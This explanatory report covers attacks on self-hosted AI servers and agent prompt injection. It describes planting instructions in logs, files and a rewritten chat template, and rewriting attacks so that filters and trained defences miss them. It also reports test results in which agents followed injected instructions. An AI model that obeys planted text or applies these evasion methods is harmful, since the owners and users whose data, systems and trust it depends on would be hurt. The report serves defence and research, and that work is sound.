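A flaw called Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) let strangers read part of an Ollama server's memory. Ollama can build a new model from an uploaded file. The file includes a figure for how much data it contains, which older versions of Ollama did not check. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the file and copied whatever came next in memory into the new model.

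Ollama can also upload models to other servers, so the attacker could have it send the new model, with the copied memory inside, to their own server. None of these requests required a login.

OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, says the leaked memory could include other users' conversations, the operator's instructions and API keys. The contents of any leak would have depended on what was stored next to the file's data. Cyera, which found the flaw, warns that the damage could be greater where developers run coding agents through Ollama, because the contents of their files pass through the same memory.

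Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, released on February 25, 2026, by checking the stated size against the real one. But according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), the release notes didn't present it as a security update, and Cyera didn't announce the flaw until May 5. For almost ten weeks, attackers could study the corrected code while many owners had no particular reason to install it.

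CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had noted no exploitation as of May 4, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482*. This is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, because the attack causes no crash or error message. NewMaxx therefore advises owners whose older servers were open to the internet to replace any keys stored in Ollama's settings. The update doesn't add a login, so strangers who can reach an updated server can still use it.

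### Tools and rewritten instructions

A stranger who can reach an exposed agent can give it instructions directly instead of planting them in the data it reads. The instructions arrive as an ordinary user message, so filters that check logs or web pages for hidden instructions would miss them.

An exposed MCP server can make this even easier, because the stranger can call its tools directly instead of manipulating a model into calling them. Cohen and Fogel list servers that give access to files, databases, command shells and services such as Slack and GitHub. They think the group looking for MCP servers was preparing to move deeper into companies' networks, but this is an inference, because the group's traffic consisted of reconnaissance.

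The 2025 versions of the MCP standard made authorisation optional, so a server could comply and still have no login. A server that used authorisation had to reject access tokens issued for another service. That rule limits the damage from a stolen token, but it doesn't protect a server that doesn't require tokens.

A stranger may also be able to change the instructions a model receives in other people's conversations. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia software for running AI agents, that allowed this (CVE-2026-65105). The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) explains that one way of setting up NemoClaw on Windows left Ollama open to a trick called DNS rebinding.

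The attack begins when the victim visits a malicious web page. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server, and the attacker then changes it to point to the victim's Ollama. The browser still treats this as the same website, so it lets a script on the page send requests to Ollama.

The script could then rewrite the model's chat template, according to *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026). Every message passes through the template on its way to the model, so an instruction hidden there would enter every later conversation. The instruction would be invisible to the agent software because Ollama applies the template after the agent sends its messages. Clearing the agent's memory or logs wouldn't remove it.

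Ollama checks which website a browser's request comes from, but Cross says DNS rebinding bypasses this check when Ollama listens on anything other than the local address. Restoring the local address, which is the default, should therefore block the attack, though the agent might then need another way to reach the model.

Strangers add models to open servers. Cornelißen reports that 3,091 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers in Rapid7's November scan listed models with odd labels, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817 servers, a model came from an IP address rather than a domain name. The labels may only mark servers that somebody had tested, and you can't tell from a model's name whether it contains hidden instructions.

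### Requests from inside the network

A flaw in LMDeploy (CVE-2026-33626) let strangers use a server to contact machines on its owner's private network that they couldn't reach themselves. LMDeploy runs AI models, including some that can describe images. When a user gives such a model the web address of an image, LMDeploy fetches it. Older versions would fetch any address, including one that works only inside the owner's network. Security engineers call this kind of attack server-side request forgery (SSRF).

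On Amazon's cloud, one such internal address gives out temporary credentials for the owner's account. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy server. The attacker tried this address first, then checked for databases and other services on the same machine. The attacker also tested whether the server could contact the outside world. The session took eight minutes and ten requests.

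Version 0.12.3 of LMDeploy rejects addresses of this kind. Sysdig also recommends requiring Amazon's newer credential system, which gives credentials only to programs with a session token. An attacker using the LMDeploy flaw can't make the type of request needed to get that token.

### Control of the machine

An attacker who can run commands on the server can read its files, install programs and try to reach other systems, whether or not the AI software allows it.

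Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's servers, uses them to find new victims, and lets its operator control them remotely. To find the operator's current address, PoeLLM picks four words from a poem on GitHub and converts them to numbers. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, who discovered it, say that most victims appear to run AI software such as LiteLLM or Ollama. Hundreds of others ran unrelated programs, including a PDF converter.

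According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the PoeLLM botnet probably got into LiteLLM servers through CVE-2026-42271, a flaw that let callers run commands on the server without checking their role. LiteLLM fixed it in April 2026. The researchers didn't explain how PoeLLM got into Ollama servers, so the botnet isn't evidence that anyone exploited Bleeding Llama, which only let attackers read memory.

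NEAR AI, a company that runs models for customers, had a confirmed data breach in November 2026. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, another program for running models, to run code on one server. From there, they reached an older internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also accessed the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents, and the logs contained two customers' API keys.

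The attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in a confidential mode. That mode protects data from NEAR AI and the owner of the hardware, but the attacker's code was running inside the protected environment. The company has since patched the flaw, revoked the exposed API keys and replaced the affected credentials.

### Patching within half a day

Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the LMDeploy flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which Sysdig thinks was enough to build an attack.

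The interval comes from one attacker and one decoy, so it doesn't show how quickly attackers would find a typical LMDeploy server. Attackers may also have had more time than it suggests, because the project's own page had carried an advisory for about three and a half days before the attempt. But Sysdig set up its decoy only after the main advisory, so it could have missed an earlier attack elsewhere.

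Even so, operators of public servers can't rely on patching alone. Sysdig warns that monthly patching is too slow, but even installing every fix the next working day could be too late. If strangers can't reach a server, its owner has more time to test an update before installing it.

Bleeding Llama is a reason to install ordinary updates as well as urgent ones. Owners who routinely installed new versions were protected before the flaw became public, while those who waited for a security warning were vulnerable for another ten weeks.

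NewMaxx reports that Ollama's updater for Windows didn't verify the programs it downloaded, so an attacker who could interfere with the download could install their own program. This separate flaw had no published fix on May 10, 2026. NewMaxx therefore advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates, which would normally help protect them, and install new versions by hand.

Installing a patch late is still much better than never installing it. LiteLLM's fix came out in April, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June. PoeLLM was still infecting new servers when Black Lotus Labs published its findings in the autumn.

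### Which defence stops which attack

An owner can remove much of the danger by keeping strangers from connecting. The other defences matter because some services have to be public and attackers can steal credentials or find a way inside.

| Defence | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local listening address | Connections from other computers | Programs on the same computer can still connect, and a proxy or tunnel can make the service public |
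| Gateway with a login | Use by anyone without credentials | An attacker steals a login or exploits a flaw in the gateway |
| Separate network | Movement from the AI server to other systems | The attacker can still read data on the server itself |
| Narrow keys, changed often | Long use of a stolen key, or its use on other services | The attacker uses the key before it expires |
| Spending limits | An unlimited bill | Small thefts go unnoticed, and a limit can cut off the owner too |
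| Restricted outbound requests | Sending stolen data out and downloading malicious programs | The server can still contact any address on the permitted list |
| Fast patching | Attacks through known flaws | The service still has no login, or attackers know of a flaw before the developer does |
| Scans of one's own addresses | Forgotten servers and tunnels staying open | Scans don't detect stolen keys |

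NewMaxx recommends restricting access to Ollama before updating it, because an update fixes only the flaws the developers know about. If people need to use Ollama remotely, the owner has to put a gateway with a login in front of it. The gateway needs patching too. Besides the LiteLLM flaw that PoeLLM probably used, Google and Mandiant describe another (CVE-2026-40217) that let an attacker turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

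Replacing a stolen key may not remove an intruder who has had time to create other keys or accounts. One group that Google tracks tried to generate more keys in its victims' cloud projects. Another intruder disguised a new account as an internal tool for reducing bills. After a theft, a company therefore needs to replace the stolen key and look for unfamiliar accounts, keys and AI services.

Spending limits cap the bill, while budget alerts only tell somebody that costs are rising. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports that Google recommends both, and that it wants security teams as well as finance departments to see billing data. CrowdStrike, the security company that reported the case with 200,000 requests, says some attackers deliberately run up a victim's costs. A strict limit can also help an attacker who wants to disrupt the company, because the company's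 own AI service might stop working until somebody raises the limit.

Neither measure protects a company that runs Ollama on its own hardware, because no provider bills it by the token. Clark suggests watching for unusual numbers of requests instead.

Restrictions on outbound requests could have interrupted several of these attacks. Bleeding Llama required the server to upload a model to the attacker, and PoeLLM had to download its malicious program. Sysdig recommends allowing AI servers to contact only the places where they store models and send logs. This rule would be awkward for an assistant that has to browse the web, so its owner might run the browsing tool and the model on separate machines.

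For a chatbot that has to be open to the public, Cohen and Fogel recommend limits on how often each visitor can use it and on total use. They also advise blocking the addresses they link to silver.inc. Blocking takes little effort but probably won't help for long, since attackers can easily change addresses. The mining script sent to Symantec's decoy came only a day after the agent's instructions, from a different address.

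Owners can find their own exposed servers the same way attackers do. Clark recommends scanning a company's addresses for Ollama's standard port, 11434. The scan should also cover other ports, since many Ollama servers don't use the standard one.

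## Can models and filters reject injected instructions?

A login keeps strangers from using an AI service, but text they write can still reach it through logs, web pages and email. Developers therefore try to make AI systems ignore instructions in that text. They mark the text as untrusted, train the model to give it less authority, or add a filter that looks for attacks. These methods block many known attacks, but most do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

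### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues described in 2024, changes how untrusted text looks to the model. The simplest version puts markers around the text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Another puts an unusual character between all the words, so an attacker can't end the marked passage early with a fake closing marker. A third encodes the whole text in a form a capable model can still read.

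At the museum, the software would mark the note about lemon cake in one of these ways before the log assistant read it. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the attacker's words don't come last.

Both methods are easy to add because they change only the prompt. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside Prompt Shields, the filter that missed every false diagnosis in the AIOps tests. But the model can ignore the marks, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style can affect a model more than role tags do.

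### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer can also train the model to respect such distinctions. In an instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text that tools return. The model learns from examples in which these sources conflict.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train models to resist injections. StruQ adds an injection to the data and trains the model to give the same answer it would have given without one. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train the model to prefer a response that serves the user over one that obeys the injection.

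Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts whole tasks and earns a reward for good results. A typical reward is

reward = *U* × (1 − *A*)

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it doesn't. The agent earns the reward only by doing the user's task and not the attacker's. Without *U*, it could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

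Even so, training can make an agent less useful. When He, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy correct actions, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40 percent to about 16 percent. It also became harder to hijack, though perhaps partly because it got less done.

### Guardrails for text and actions

Most guardrails inspect text before the agent reads it. Many are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Some block a suspicious document entirely, while others, such as DataFilter, try to remove only the injection.

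A developer can add a filter without changing the main model, but the filter may also block text the agent needs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier. With either one, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by a quarter to a half.

Other guardrails check what the agent is about to do. In *LogJack*, checking commands worked better than checking the logs that suggested them. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests why the agent proposed an action. It reruns the step with a version of the outside text that keeps the relevant facts but weakens anything that works like a command. If the agent still proposes roughly the same action, the user's request probably led to it. If it doesn't, the outside text probably did, and AttriGuard blocks the action.

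In tests on four models, AttriGuard blocked all the fixed attacks, and agents completed only about 3 percent fewer ordinary tasks. AttriGuard roughly doubled the agents' token use because it runs steps more than once.

AttriGuard isn't designed to stop attacks that only distort what the model writes, such as a misleading summary of a log. It also doesn't cover requests that leave the choice of actions entirely to outside text, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". Tenet's forged error reports come close to this case, because the developer asks the agent to fix whatever problems the reports describe.

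### Nineteen models on long tasks

*INFUSE* tests agents on 40 long tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, which they carry out by typing commands into a shell. Researchers at Vanderbilt University planted instructions in the files, file names, settings and command output that the agents would encounter. The 56 attack scenarios included stealing keys, corrupting data and creating administrator accounts. They collected 41,824 attack runs from 19 models, including 26,220 runs without any added defence.

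In the undefended runs, the average attack success rate was 19.6 percent when a language model judged the transcripts and 15.4 percent when automatic checks looked for concrete results, such as stolen files. The language model's figure may be too low, because the model tended to miss successful attacks in a comparison with human reviewers.

The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9 percent for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A spending cap cut Sonnet's runs short, so its low rate isn't evidence of robustness. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the next lowest rate, 8.4 percent each.

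More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.28). Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3 percent of the time, about three times as often as against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94 percent of the attacked runs, and it often treated the injected instruction as another step. The skill that makes an agent useful can therefore also help an attacker. The rate fell to 12.6 percent for the later GPT-5.4, so capable models can also become more resistant.

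The researchers then tested defences with five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. They chose tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable, so the rates are much higher than in the full benchmark.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injections | 14.3% |
| Labelled markers around outside text | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% |
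| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The explicit instructions worked best, but about one attack in seven still succeeded, even though nobody had rewritten the attacks to get around them. The instructions' effect on usefulness also varied by model. Under attack, they raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 17. The comparison between defences is slightly uneven because most tests of the first three covered only seven of the ten tasks.

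Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are designed to detect unsafe content in chats, so their results don't show how well a filter trained on injections would have done.

An agent's software also affects its vulnerability. The researchers replayed 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and only 102 succeeded again. The different tools may have helped, but some of the drop could be chance, because an attack that worked once might also have failed on a second try in the original software.

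### Why fixed attacks make defences look safer

Developers often test a defence on a published set of attacks. If they also design or train the defence using similar attacks, it may learn to recognise the wording of those attacks without getting much better at resisting attackers.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tests. They kept each attacker's goal and the position of the injection, but made the request look like a normal part of the user's work. The success rate rose from 6.2 to 20.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3 to 54.2 percent against a guardrail called TSGuard. This fits the experiments on poisoned logs.

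A determined attacker would keep changing the attack until it worked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest to stop prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an automated attack for each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

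Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. On a smaller set of scenarios tried by both, the automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These rates show that a well-equipped attacker can break the defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The automated attacks on filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which someone who plants text in a stranger's log would not have.

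Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker. The attacker could learn only how often each injection succeeded, and had six rounds to improve the injection using a language model. The adapted attacks still got past several defences that had looked strong. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
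|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Nasr and colleagues | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| AttriGuard | Its developers | 0% | 6.6% |

How often adaptive attacks succeed depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time against PIGuard and more than 90 percent of the time against ProtectAI's classifier. The protected models were different, but the attackers also had far more information and computing power. AttriGuard's low rate is encouraging because its developers adapted the attack method used by Nasr and colleagues, and attacks succeeded 29.5 to 82 percent of the time against the other defences they tested. Independent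 attackers may still find weaknesses that the developers missed.

A fixed test can also make a defence look effective when the model itself is resisting the attack. Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack worked only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter added to that agent would have looked almost perfect.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the user's request is vague. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the request specified the action and its details, and 54.2 percent of the time when it left the action to outside text, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. In the second case, the injection can look like ordinary data because the agent is supposed to take instructions from the data. An engineer who asks an agent to find and fix the cause of an outage makes a similarly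 open request.

### Training on more attacks

Developers can generate new attacks automatically and use them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models. OpenAI said it needed such methods because its latest models had saturated common robustness tests, so the tests could no longer show much improvement.

Training an agent on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The result comes from *PIPETTE*, in which He, Wang and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

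The researchers ran both tools on 560 practice tasks, then trained agents on the successful attacks. PISmith collected more attacks in every case. The researchers then tested the trained agents against three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. The table shows how many of those tasks each agent failed under the most successful attack.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
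|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3 4B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Only the first comparison shows a large difference. The Llama comparisons are also a poor test of the effect of collection size, because PISmith found only about 7 percent more attacks than RL-Hammer (1,783 versus 1,671). For Qwen, PISmith found 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but the larger collection gave a much worse result with one training method and a slightly better one with the other. These tests show that more attacks don't guarantee better protection, but they're weak evidence that more attacks reduce protection.

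They also don't show that the training was harmful. Zorz explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked an untrained Qwen3 4B on them. Even the weaker Qwen agent resisted the new attacks on more than half of these tasks.

He, Wang and colleagues suspect that the tools kept repeating a few tricks. Both tools tried to encourage variety, but they measured it by differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick. *AutoPI* (2026) adds that researchers have no shared classification of injection techniques for comparing attacks and defences, which makes it hard to tell how varied a collection of attacks is.

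PIPETTE gives its attack tool an extra reward for successful attacks that earlier techniques don't explain, and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On the same 40 tasks, attackers who made around 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most four. The trained Qwen agent completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original. The models were small, so it's unclear how much the method would improve the largest commercial ones.

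### What developers report

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on a benchmark of indirect injections developed by the security company Gray Swan. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 percent.

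Other developers' models did much worse on this test. With 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

Results for the same model can vary greatly between settings. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding test without extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

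VentureBeat reports that adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. The attacks may have been harder than those used on Opus 4.6, so these rates don't necessarily show that Opus 4.8 was worse at resisting injection in coding.

OpenAI's latest figures are less clear. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, attributes the indirect injection score to an OpenAI report of October 7 and gives 99.99 percent for direct injection. If the indirect score is the share of attacks resisted, about 2.9 percent succeeded. That looks similar to Opus 5's 2 percent, but Anthropic's figure is for up to 15 attempts, and the tests may have differed in other ways.

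Gray Swan's tracker provides a check on the developers' claims. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. The rate for Nvidia's openly downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies that choose a model partly because they can run it themselves may therefore need much stronger protection around it.

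A perfect score applies only to the attacks in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 runs against Claude Code's Auto Mode succeeded. It also describes a researcher's later attack that worked about 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a reproducible attack would still disprove a claim of immunity.

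### How one percent becomes 63 percent

A low success rate can be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. PYMNTS describes a 1 percent rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

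For a chance *p* per attempt and *n* independent attempts, the general formula is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Real attempts usually aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and the attack always works in one and never works in the other 99. The attacker succeeds in 1 percent of the scenarios whether they make one attempt in each or 100.

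This effect is weaker in published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts against that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The next table compares reported rates for repeated attempts with those the formula predicts.

| Model | Attempts | Reported rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
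| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula is close for a few attempts but badly overestimates the rate after 100. It could also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the next attempt.

Someone who plants text in logs would probably get less feedback but could reach many more targets. If they sent the same payload to 100 companies whose agents used the same model and similar software, the results would tend to be alike, so the payload might fail at almost all of them or succeed at many. Sending 100 different payloads would give the attacker more chances to find one that works.

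### Is the weakness permanent?

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, said in a June 2026 report that the weakness to prompt injection may be structural. David C of the NCSC had already argued that it comes from how language models work.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. So the disagreement is partly about how rare successful attacks can become, and whether that would be rare enough.

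The adaptive tests support the sceptics' view that current defences offer no guarantee. Nasr and colleagues broke defences based on prompting, training and filtering, so the problem isn't confined to one technique. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences, with attacks succeeding more than 50 percent of the time against each (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). These results don't prove that every future defence will fail. Both studies predate models such as Opus 5, so their success rates don't show how often attacks on it would succeed.

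The developers' figures show that training and safeguards can make attacks much harder. On the same benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The sceptics claim only that some risk will remain, and a rate of 2 percent is consistent with that.

Not every developer's rate has fallen much, either. OpenAI's rate on the benchmark fell only from 20.8 percent with GPT-5.5 to 20 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open models in Gray Swan's tracker remain far more vulnerable. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that they now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

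Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do.

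## Can a system limit the harm of an instruction it fails to detect?

An injected instruction can use only the data and tools that the agent already has. A developer can therefore assume that some injections will get past the model and its filters, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm they can do. Much of this approach is the old principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires.

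### Two rules about dangerous combinations

The "lethal trifecta" is a warning about which permissions not to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. In his collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers outside communication the easiest to remove in most cases.

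Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it handles "untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it can reach "sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it is able to "change state or communicate externally"

Changing state means altering something, such as a file or a setting. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to supervise the agent, or there has to be another reliable check on it.

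The rules give different answers for an agent that does damage without leaking anything. Suppose the museum has an agent that repairs its booking server. The agent reads error records containing strangers' text and can change the server's settings, but a firewall blocks all its outside connections. An injection could make it delete every booking. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover this case because it concerns data theft, and no data leaves the museum. Meta's Rule of Two would require supervision because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to a sensitive system and can change that system.

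But the Rule of Two can miss damage to a system that nobody has classed as sensitive. Suppose another agent reads comments on the museum's public blog and can edit or delete posts. The blog holds nothing private, so the agent might count as having only properties A and C, yet a stranger's comment could make it delete every post. Willison raised this objection in *New prompt injection papers*, noting that untrusted input and the ability to change state can together do harm without property B. A developer could class the blog as sensitive because the museum would not want to lose it. But by that standard almost any system worth changing is sensitive, so property B would exclude very few systems.

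Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. In its main example, the developer of an email assistant can let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The developer of an agent that reads logs can't easily use the first option, because the agent has to investigate text written by strangers. The developer therefore has to restrict the agent's access to private data or the actions it can take.

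### Fixing the plan first

A developer can also restrict the order of an agent's steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle to some degree.

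| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
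| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the models without tools | Change the data passing through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

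Plan-then-execute is the most useful of these for understanding the rest. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant commits to two steps, reading today's calendar and emailing the boss, before it opens the calendar. An instruction that a stranger planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

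The model might depart from its plan, so something other than the model has to enforce the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a version in which a trusted program, called a runtime monitor, allows or denies every tool call.

How much protection this gives depends on the tools in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two ordinary commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The standard command for finding files can also run other programs on the files it finds. The researchers therefore recommend giving the agent a search tool that can only search.

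A fixed plan is limiting when each step depends on the result of the last. An agent that answers questions from a database, for example, cannot add a query after seeing the results. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents often have to change their plans, especially when debugging, because nobody can know in advance which files or logs will matter. Even a missing piece of software can leave an agent stuck if its plan is fixed.

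Xiang and colleagues would let the agent revise its plan but check each revision. They accept that a model may have to do some of the checking, which brings back the original problem if that model reads the attacker's text. They would therefore show the model only a short, structured description of the proposed change and ask it one narrow question. Their position paper argues for this design but does not test it.

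### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The model without tools reads the notes and returns an address, which may be the attacker's if someone has planted an instruction in the notes. The planning model never sees the address, so it sends the document to the attacker.

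The researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by recording the origin of every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the museum, the request might be to find the teacher's address in the latest email from Oakfield School and send the details of the visit there. CaMeL would turn this into a short program, roughly like this invented one:

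```
email = latest_email(school="Oakfield")
address = ask_reader("Find the teacher's address", email)
details = booking_details(school="Oakfield")
send_email(to=address, text=details)
```

The system then handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. It hasn't seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the email came from outside.
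3. The quarantined model, called `ask_reader` here, reads the email. It has no tools, and it has to answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the museum's policy. If the address is on a list of known contacts, the message goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter asks the user.

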